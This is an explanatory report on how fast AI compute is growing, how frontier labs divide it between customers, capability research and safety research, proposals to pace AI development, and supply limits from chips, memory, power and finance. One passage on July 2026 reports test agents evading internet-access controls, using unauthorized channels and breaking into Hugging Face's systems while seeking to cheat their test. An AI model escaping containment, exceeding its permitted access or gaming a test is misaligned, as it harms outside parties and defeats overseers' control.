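# How fast AI computing power can grow, who controls it, and how it is divided between safety and capability research

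## What compute is and what AI companies use it for

Compute is the computing power that people use to build and run artificial intelligence. It comes from AI chips, which are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development, lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Developers train the model by adjusting those numbers over weeks or months of calculation until it does what they want. Each answer the trained model gives then takes more calculation, which is called inference. Training and inference both need chips, and the best chips are expensive and in short supply.

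The scarcity matters most at the frontier labs, the companies or company divisions that develop the most capable models. Of these, Epoch AI most closely follows OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Each lab has to divide its chips between paying customers, research that makes the next model more capable, and research that makes models safer. How they do so was an internal business matter for years, but in 2026 it became a subject of public argument.

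### Capacity and quantity

People use the word "compute" in two senses, usually without saying which they mean. It can mean capacity, which is the stock of chips a company has at a given time, weighted by how powerful they are. It can also mean the amount of calculation a particular task uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Multiplying capacity by running time gives the amount of calculation the chips can do.

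Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put Nvidia's H100 chip at up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. An H100 draws about 700 watts at full load, so its peak speed is close to $10^{15}$ operations per second. A hundred thousand of them running for ninety days could perform at most about $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Real training runs fall well below that maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

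Figures for a model's training compute measure quantity, while figures for data centers and for the compute a company owns or rents measure capacity.

### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Counting chips is a poor way to measure capacity, since a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI converts everything into H100-equivalents (H100e), taking as its reference the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024:

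$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip}}{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100}}$$

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is weaker than an H100, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 1.5 of them as one H100e. It estimates that by January 2026 Amazon had around 1.3 million Trainium2s at two sites built for Anthropic. That is a little under 900,000 H100e.

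The measure is based on chips' specified peak speeds. Two chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory, networking and software, and so in how much useful work they do in an hour. Epoch AI acknowledges this and still considers peak speed the most useful single number. That seems right for comparing whole fleets, but peak speed would be a bad guide to which of two similar chips is better.

The other common measure of capacity is electrical power, in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Companies tend to announce their plans in gigawatts, and a data center needs enough power to run. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. A one-gigawatt data center therefore has about half the compute of a gigawatt of the same chips.

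H100e and gigawatts grow at different rates. OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed its power capacity over several years, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those disclosures into H100e:

| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity | Estimated H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | about 1,900 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | about 1,600 |
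| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | about 1,100 |

Power grew between nine and ten times in two years, while computing capacity grew about seventeen times because chips improved. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware energy efficiency rises by roughly 40 percent a year. The table doesn't independently confirm that rate, since Epoch AI derived the H100e figures largely from the power figures, and its 90 percent interval for 2025 runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. But chips are clearly becoming more efficient. A company that replaced old chips with new ones would gain compute every year without using more power, so a limit on electricity alone would not stop its compute from growing.

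Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100e could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.5 million H100e in Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, nearly as many as OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025.

### The uses that compete for a lab's chips

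Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, divides a frontier lab's compute into three uses. Serving customers is inference for people outside the lab, such as answering their questions and writing their code. Capability research trains stronger models and tests better methods for building them. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm, for example by finding out whether a model pursues goals its developers never intended. People disagree about where to draw the line between safety and capability research, because even genuine safety work can make a model more capable.

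All of these uses run on the same chips, so companies have to divide compute among them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) states that a unit of compute used for safety research neither serves customers nor advances the frontier. In a 2026 filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The same filing warns that the company could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that fits its needs badly, so the pool is not perfectly flexible. Still, a lab's managers can move a good deal of compute from one use to another without buying more chips, which makes it possible for policy to address the share each use gets.

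Much inference never reaches a customer. Labs run their own models to write code for researchers, evaluate new models, and generate the practice attempts from which a model learns in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore separates external inference, which serves customers, from internal inference, and counts internal inference as capability research when it helps improve models. The paper's capability research category also includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, and training itself. Two smaller categories cover safeguard classifiers, which monitor customer traffic for misuse, and idle compute, such as spare machines and new racks not yet switched on.

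Published examples of how compute is split vary widely. Gan starts from 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Dean and Larsen's sample report gives 64 percent to capability research, 19 percent to customers, 4 percent to safeguard classifiers and 4 percent to research that does not advance capabilities. Another 7 percent is idle, and the small remainder is customer traffic that feeds back into training. Gan labels his shares as assumptions, and Dean and Larsen present theirs as an example of what a company might publish. Epoch AI's estimate, based on reported figures, is the closest to data. It estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference for its products and research and development of all kinds. The year before, research took the larger share.

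### Experiments and final training runs

Capability research uses compute for both experiments and final training runs, which produce the models that labs release. The final run is the most visible part, and is what people usually mean by a model's "training compute". Before a lab commits months of chip time to it, researchers try many variations of the design, the data and the training method, mostly at smaller scale, and discard most of them. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to this kind of research and experimentation rather than to final training runs, and it reports the same pattern at other labs. The estimate is two years old, and labs do not publish the figures needed to check it.

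If it still roughly holds, training compute, which many published trends track, captures only a minority of what a lab spends on making models more capable. A rule that applied only to large training runs would then not cover most capability research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, worries that under such a rule researchers would keep finding better methods while large runs waited for approval, and that the stored-up improvements could then produce a sudden jump once approval came.

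### A fixed share of a growing stock

Percentages of compute are easy to misread, because the total keeps growing. In Gan's scenario the stock doubles every six months, so a constant share $s$ amounts, after $t$ months, to

$$s \times 2^{t/6}$$

of the stock at the start. With $s$ at 5 percent, safety research has twice as much compute after half a year, four times as much after a year, and eight times as much after eighteen months. By then the 5 percent share equals 40 percent of everything the lab had at the beginning. Gan describes the six-month doubling as illustrative and based on a fast case, Anthropic's recent growth in compute spending. With slower growth the effect is the same but takes longer.

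The same arithmetic applies to limits. If the lab cuts capability research from 50 percent of its compute to 25 percent, that research will be using as much compute six months later as it did before the cut, because the lab's total compute will have doubled. A cap on capability research's share of compute keeps the research below the level it would otherwise have reached, but doesn't stop it from growing.

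A promise of a fixed amount, on the other hand, becomes a smaller share of a company's compute as its fleet grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI, which means making such systems pursue the goals people intend. One fifth of the 103,000 H100e that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI at the end of that year would be about 21,000 H100e, or little more than 1 percent of its fleet two years later. The true figure depends on what OpenAI counted as "secured", which may have included chips on order. How much compute such a pledge provides also depends on whether the percentage applies to what the company has when it makes the pledge or to what it has at each later date.

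### The events of July 2026 and the idea of pacing

The division of compute became a public question after two events in July 2026. Early that month, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, running them with reduced safeguards as agents (systems that carry out long series of actions on their own). According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorized channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One main reason was that they were looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, calling the incident a "warning shot". It delayed training runs for its most advanced models and moved significantly more compute into monitoring. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's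 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The second event was an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. More than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed it by the next day, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers argued that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun human understanding and control, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown.

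The letter asked for the ability to brake if that becomes necessary, not for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, which notes that the signers disagree among themselves. They left others to work out what braking would involve. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy for it, defines pacing as intervening to delay when developers reach AI of a given capability. Delaying only the release of a finished model isn't pacing, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes this point about a lab that finishes a model on schedule and keeps it from the public for an extra six months of tests.

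The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, prefers a conditional version. It would first specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks. It would then give companies incentives to move compute and staff toward serving customers or making further automation safer, but only after research crossed a threshold. Lifland's definition covers both this arrangement and a standing limit that applies whatever the risk assessments find.

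All of these versions face the problem of measuring capability, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on the ChinaTalk podcast that nobody can measure the frontier. Compute shares are attractive partly because an auditor can, at least in principle, count chip-hours without first determining how capable a model is. Within about a week of the letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had turned the request into minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, and limited capability research to whatever remained.

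## How fast AI compute is growing

A fixed share of AI compute provides more computing power as the total grows, so any argument about shares needs figures for the total and its growth rate. Chipmakers mostly don't disclose how many AI chips they sell. The best public figures are Epoch AI's estimates, which are precise enough to show the trend but not to detect differences of 10 or 20 percent.

### The world stock

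Epoch AI's *Methodology* covers the main AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI divides each company's reported revenue among its chip models and estimates how many chips would account for it. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists about 422,000 H100s and H200s (a later version of the H100) for the last quarter of 2023. At $25,000 each, they come to $10.6 billion. The 90 percent range is 356,000 to 501,000 chips.

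Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, partly because Nvidia has disclosed shipments of its two main recent chip generations, and least confident in its estimates for Amazon's Trainium. Known data centers set a minimum for Trainium, but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world total, so that total is more reliable than the weakest estimates in it.

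By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these chips were running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months from delivery to earning money, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The lag from sale to use can be longer, because a chipmaker may record a sale before a cloud company takes delivery, for example when the chips go to a server manufacturer first. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if this lag is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. The lag matters this much because the stock roughly tripled during the year.

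The total stock of AI computing power can grow at a different rate from sales. In late October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold, as Nvidia's H100 reached a market that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just created. After a surge like that, the stock grows faster than sales for a while, because the new chips add to a small existing stock. If sales then grow at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate gradually approaches that of sales.

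If the stock tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025, it started the year at about 6.7 million and gained about 13.3 million. If additions were 2.5 times as large in 2026, they would total about 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times its level a year earlier. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6 times. The tripling in 2025 therefore looks like the end of the 2023 surge, and a figure nearer 2.5 is a better guide to the present rate.

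It is unclear whether growth is slowing further. Epoch AI finds some evidence that it is, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the quarter that ended in July. Shipments of Google's TPUs suggest that growth isn't slowing, though the figures cover only one quarter from one supplier. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are more powerful. That equals a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

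Running AI agents takes memory and communication between chips as well as peak speed. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for these and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in the same year that capacity measured by peak speed grew 2.6 times. The H100e figures in this section therefore probably understate how quickly the world's ability to run agents is growing.

The largest data centers are also growing faster than worldwide additions of AI compute. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* shows that the capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold per year. The largest had 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025.

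### OpenAI's fleet

OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold in 2024 and 4.5-fold in 2025, a seventeenfold increase over the two years.

Epoch AI converted the gigawatts that OpenAI disclosed into a number of chips, using the power ratings of Nvidia's leading chips and servers and assumptions about which generations OpenAI rented each year. It also assumed that OpenAI's figures covered only computing equipment. If they included cooling and other overheads, OpenAI's fleet would be up to 30 percent smaller than estimated. This error would affect all three years similarly, so the estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimated fleet size.

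Spending offers a partly independent check. OpenAI reportedly paid $16 billion for cloud computing in 2025, and dividing that by plausible hourly rents gives a broadly similar fleet. A fleet growing from 0.4 to 1.7 million H100e averages about a million over the year, so $16 billion spread over 8,760 hours is about $1.80 per H100e per hour. Neither method counts the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, which would add perhaps 25 percent, and at most 50.

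A lab's fleet of chips has to grow about fourfold a year to keep up with its own training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of the largest AI computing clusters, estimates that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold per year since 2010. As long as the fleet grows at the same rate, each new model can use four times the compute of the last without taking a larger share of the lab's chips.

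OpenAI plans to continue at close to this pace. It committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, and its internal forecasts put its 2027 capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, its power capacity would be growing 2.5 times per year, a little slower than before. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. With more efficient chips, both companies' computing power would grow roughly fourfold for another year.

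### From spending to computing power

The five largest US hyperscalers own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates, so their capex gives an early sign of how much compute is coming. Charles Fitzgerald, an investor and writer who tracks this spending, compiled the guidance of four of them, leaving out Oracle. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, shows how their plans for 2026 changed over the year:

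| Company | Plan in January ($ billion) | Plan in October ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They had made most of the increases to their spending plans by July. Microsoft has since cut its planned spending by $5 billion. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

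Fitzgerald notes that the third quarter's spending equaled 84 percent of what the four spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Growing from that to about $730 billion in two years requires 71 percent growth per year, which fits the steady 70 percent that Epoch AI gives for the hyperscalers. Not all of the money goes to AI chips. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and about 35 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went to data centers rather than to servers and networking. But if the share spent on chips stays roughly constant, chip spending grows at about the same rate as total capex.

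Computing power grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it every year:

$$\text{growth in new compute} = \text{growth in spending} \times \text{growth in performance per dollar}$$

Epoch AI uses a long-run improvement in chips' performance per dollar of about 30 percent per year. At that rate, spending that grows by 70 percent buys $1.7 \times 1.3 \approx 2.2$ times as much new compute. More recently, Epoch AI's Venkat Somala found that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year, after inflation, as buyers moved to newer generations. Using that figure gives $1.7 \times 1.49 \approx 2.5$, which matches the growth in quarterly sales that Epoch AI measured. Both the 49 percent and the measured growth draw on the same kind of chip-sales estimates, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Only the capex figures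 come directly from company accounts.

The top of Epoch AI's range, threefold growth, matches 2025, when the stock of AI compute tripled while hyperscaler capex rose 70 percent. Because the stock is now larger, the same rise in spending increases it by a somewhat smaller factor.

### How long two labs can outgrow the world

In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute grew faster than the world's total, so their share of it rose. A company can increase its share without any new chips being made by renting existing ones. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100e of compute.

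Epoch AI worked out how long this can continue in what it calls a naive illustration. Two labs start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share after $t$ years is

$$s(t) = 20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

It doubles when $(4/3)^t = 2$, which takes $\ln 2 / \ln(4/3) \approx 2.4$ years. With the world's starting compute set at 100, the whole path looks like this:

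| Year | World | Two labs | Everyone else | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |

In the sixth year the labs would need more compute than exists, and shortages would begin well before that. Everyone else's compute would grow 2.75-fold in the first year but only 28 percent in the fifth. That group includes Google and Meta, which own much of the hardware and want it for their own models and advertising systems. Other customers have reserved capacity through long-term contracts. The labs could pay to buy them out, but Epoch AI reported in May that rents for AI chips had already risen about 30 percent in 2026. The labs' compute would probably fall below the table's figures after three or four years.

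The starting share of 20 percent is reasonable. Epoch AI's later median estimates for the two labs add up to about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is 18 percent of the world total if 16 million chips were running, or 24 percent if 12 million were. The result depends much more on the gap between the two growth rates. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold per year, as recent sales suggest, and the labs still quadruple theirs, their share doubles in a year and a half and reaches 100 percent in less than three and a half years. The time is also shorter if more labs are counted. The five best-supplied developers together had somewhat under half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so their combined share could not triple.

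### Why the growth rates must converge

The growth in a lab's compute is the growth in the world's compute multiplied by the growth in the lab's share of it. When that share can't rise any further, the second factor is one, and the lab's compute grows only as fast as the world's. Labs could then keep quadrupling their compute only if the world's total also quadrupled.

With performance per dollar improving by 30 to 49 percent per year, fourfold annual growth in new compute would require spending to multiply by 2.7 to 3.1 each year. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Two years of growth at the lower rate would take it above $7 trillion a year. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

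AI progress can continue even if compute grows more slowly, and Epoch AI says it sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029. Constant spending still adds to the stock of compute. Suppose the stock has just grown 2.5-fold in a year, so that 60 percent of it is new. If spending then stays flat while chips keep improving by 30 percent per year, the stock grows 78 percent in the next year and 57 percent in the year after, nearly tripling in two years. Few old chips would be retired in that time, since Google gives the useful life of its servers as six years. Researchers can also find better methods and train new models with the compute they already have. A later section covers how much the speed of their work depends on extra compute.

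### Slowdown or continued growth

Forecasts of compute growth differ less than their headlines suggest. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts continued growth. It projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold per year, from 10 million H100e to 100 million by the end of 2027, as chip efficiency improves 1.35-fold and chip production grows 1.65-fold each year. Epoch AI puts the stock at 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Reaching 100 million two years later would require 2.24-fold growth per year, which is slower than recent growth.

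Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth in AI compute will slow. Investors don't commit a thousand times more money at once, because it might be wasted. They prefer to scale up in steps of perhaps ten times and look at the returns before paying for the next step. Larger projects also have longer lead times, so each step takes longer than the one before. A tenfold step that takes two years amounts to growth of 3.2 times per year. If the next one takes three years, growth drops to 2.2 times per year, even though investors are just as willing to pay for it.

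Both forecasts assume similar rates of chip improvement, though they measure it differently. AI 2027 assumes that efficiency improves by 35 percent per year, while Epoch AI's calculations assume that performance per dollar improves by about 30 percent. The forecasts differ on whether buyers will keep raising their spending by roughly 65 or 70 percent per year before they see the returns on the previous round. They also cover different years. AI 2027's numbers stop at the end of 2027, and the strongest reasons to expect a slowdown apply mostly after that.

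Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, in line with an earlier projection, and that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Google also had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, which would be hard to abandon quickly.

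However, money is getting tighter. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Analysts at UBS, a Swiss bank, warned of "limited visibility on capex beyond 2027", according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*.

According to the same article, Wall Street forecasts that the four companies' capex could top $1 trillion in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion is likely unless there is some serious "pacing". Rising to $1 trillion from about $730 billion in 2026 would be a 37 percent increase, well below the 70 percent trend. At recent rates of improvement in chips, new compute would then roughly double instead of growing 2.5-fold. To stay on trend, the four would have to spend about $1.24 trillion.

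## What limits the rate of expansion

A company that decides to buy more AI compute usually waits a year or more before it can use any of it. In that time, a factory has to make the chips, another has to package them with memory, builders have to put up a data center, and someone has to supply the electricity. These stages partly overlap, so the slowest one determines when the new capacity comes online.

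### Fabrication and packaging

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes processors designed by other companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Every leading AI chip still goes through its factories, according to Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). The chip-industry site SemiWiki reported that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in 2026 that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A factory that TSMC approves at the end of 2026 would therefore reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

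The next fabs to add capacity are already under construction. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026), three are due: one in Tainan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Tainan in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double capacity for its newest process in 2027, and it is converting some older equipment to its 3-nanometer process, which is in short supply. Even so, supply is expected to stay tight for three years, according to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Elon Musk's planned Terafab won't change that soon, because its target for volume production is the second half of 2028, and Musk himself calls the schedule uncertain, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

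Finished processors then need packaging. TSMC's main packaging process, CoWoS, joins processors and stacks of memory in a single unit. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry estimates for CoWoS of about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. Equipment for new lines now takes up to eight months to arrive, compared with three to six months previously.

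Packaging capacity would grow 2.1-fold in a year if TSMC hits that target. The world's new compute has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so packaging could keep pace if each wafer carried 17 percent more computing power than the year before. AI 2027's forecast assumes that chips improve by 35 percent a year, which would be more than enough. Testing may still limit output. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and its Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long.

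### The memory shortage

The memory in these packages is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of chips that feed data to the processor at high speed. SK Hynix, a South Korean company that supplies HBM to Nvidia, is the world's second-largest memory chipmaker. Its chief executive said in August 2026 that the memory shortage could last through the end of 2030, according to Reuters' *SK Hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). The company is building an HBM plant in Indiana, but the plant won't reach volume production until the third quarter of 2029.

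SK Hynix repeated the forecast with its results on 28 October. It blamed difficult manufacturing processes and the long lead time for new plants, as quoted in TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026). It had already moved up its schedule for a large site at Yongin, South Korea, by 12 years. Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* that the company warned even faster construction wouldn't meet the demand it expected.

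A memory maker has an interest in predicting shortages, so its customers' behavior is better evidence. SK Hynix has signed contracts with 14 major customers, usually for five years, according to *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The contracts cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. According to the same report, SK Hynix is sold out until 2029, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless the company has promised the rest less formally. Buyers, at least, expect the shortage to last long enough to justify a five-year contract.

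Memory makers have the money to expand faster, but they can't be sure that a plant opening in 2029 will have customers. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83 trillion won ($62 billion) in the third quarter alone, about twice the minimum it plans to invest in capacity in all of 2026 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Yet its shares were still about 50 percent below their mid-year peak because investors feared that AI spending would slow. Memory makers also face new competition from ChangXin, China's largest maker of standard memory chips. Memory shares fell after ChangXin said it had adopted a new chip design.

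### Data centers

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a data center for hundreds of thousands of chips typically takes one to two years to build, and a much larger one takes up to three. But Musk's first Colossus data center took 122 days, and Meta expected its Hyperion campus, which will draw more than 1.5 GW, to take four to five years.

A campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how a project in the middle of the range turned out. Construction began in 2024, and the developer, Crusoe, aimed for 1.2 GW in 2026. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle told investors in September 2026 that it had six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI converts that to 618 megawatts and thinks the last two opened around the start of November, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this. Eight buildings of the same average size would come to about 820 megawatts.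 This may be lower than the 1.2 GW target because the two figures count different things, such as power for cooling. The project took about as long as planned, and the early buildings could start work well before the last ones were ready.

### Power and the Texas pause

New power plants take longer to build than most data centers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a very large plant would take two to three years, although the largest US plants have historically taken two to six. A data center that uses existing power plants still needs the grid operator to approve its connection. Some developers avoid the grid altogether, and Kern mentions a plant that Chevron is developing to supply Microsoft this way.

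In August 2026, Texas became the main test of whether the grid limits expansion. Developers had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, to connect an estimated 474 GW of new demand (Walton 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the grid's record demand. By comparison, outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic together at 10 to 12 GW worldwide by the end of 2026. Many of the requests are speculative, and the state's chief utility regulator has said that much of the demand won't arrive.

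On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the queue and paused new grid approvals until ERCOT finished it. The audit also slowed the approval process, because ERCOT now has to finish checking whether projects have land and permits before it starts studying how much power each can draw (KERA News, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*, 2026). It had planned to do both at once. The first group in the study had asked for 192 GW, and ERCOT had left out projects asking for over 300 GW more.

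In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centers. The regulator resumed normal reviews in November, according to KRWG's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center. But grid connections need separate approval, and Abbott had tied the grid pause to the completion of the audit. On 3 December, ERCOT was still working on the audit and had answers from 95 percent of projects. It planned to finish by 10 December and present the findings on 17 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

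Even after the audit ends, developers without approval could face uncertainty in Texas for much of 2027. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised a moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. She doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. A bill with majority support in the state senate would set new rules from September 2027.

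None of this visibly reduced the compute available in 2026. Work at Abilene continued through the pause. The pause held up projects that were still waiting for a connection, and most of them would have needed a year or more of construction before they ran any chips.

### Money

Factories, buildings and power plants limit how quickly companies can turn spending into compute, and their finances limit how much they can spend. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that capital spending already consumed most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Three of them spent more cash in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. Such a company must use its savings, borrow or sell shares. Borrowing lets it build before customers pay, but it must repay the debt even if the customers don't come.

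OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so they depend on revenue and on new investors. OpenAI's own forecasts give an idea of the sums. The $16 billion it reportedly spent on compute in 2025 paid for an average of 1.25 GW, or about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. The $50 billion it plans to spend in 2026 gives nearly the same price if its capacity reaches 5.5 GW by December. If capacity then grows to 12 GW by the end of 2027, the spending looks like this:

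| Year | Average capacity | Compute spending at $13 billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.7 GW | about $50 billion |
| 2027 | 8.75 GW | about $114 billion |
| 2028 to 2030, with no further growth | 12 GW | about $156 billion a year |

OpenAI's computing bill from 2026 to 2030 would total about $630 billion, even if the company stopped expanding at the end of 2027. This total is an extrapolation from two years of prices and not a company commitment. Cheaper computing power wouldn't necessarily reduce the bill, because newer chips do more work per watt but can cost more per gigawatt.

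So far revenue has grown quickly enough to support this kind of spending, at least at Anthropic. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. It was expected to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter, an annual rate of $24 billion.

Commitments such as Google's $924 billion in future purchases and the memory buyers' contracts are risky because they last for years, while revenue can change in a quarter. If a lab's revenue fell short, it would have to raise more money, cut its research, or find someone to take over its contracts. The cloud companies would still own the data centers and would try to rent them to others. The easiest way for them to save money would be to cut their next order of chips.

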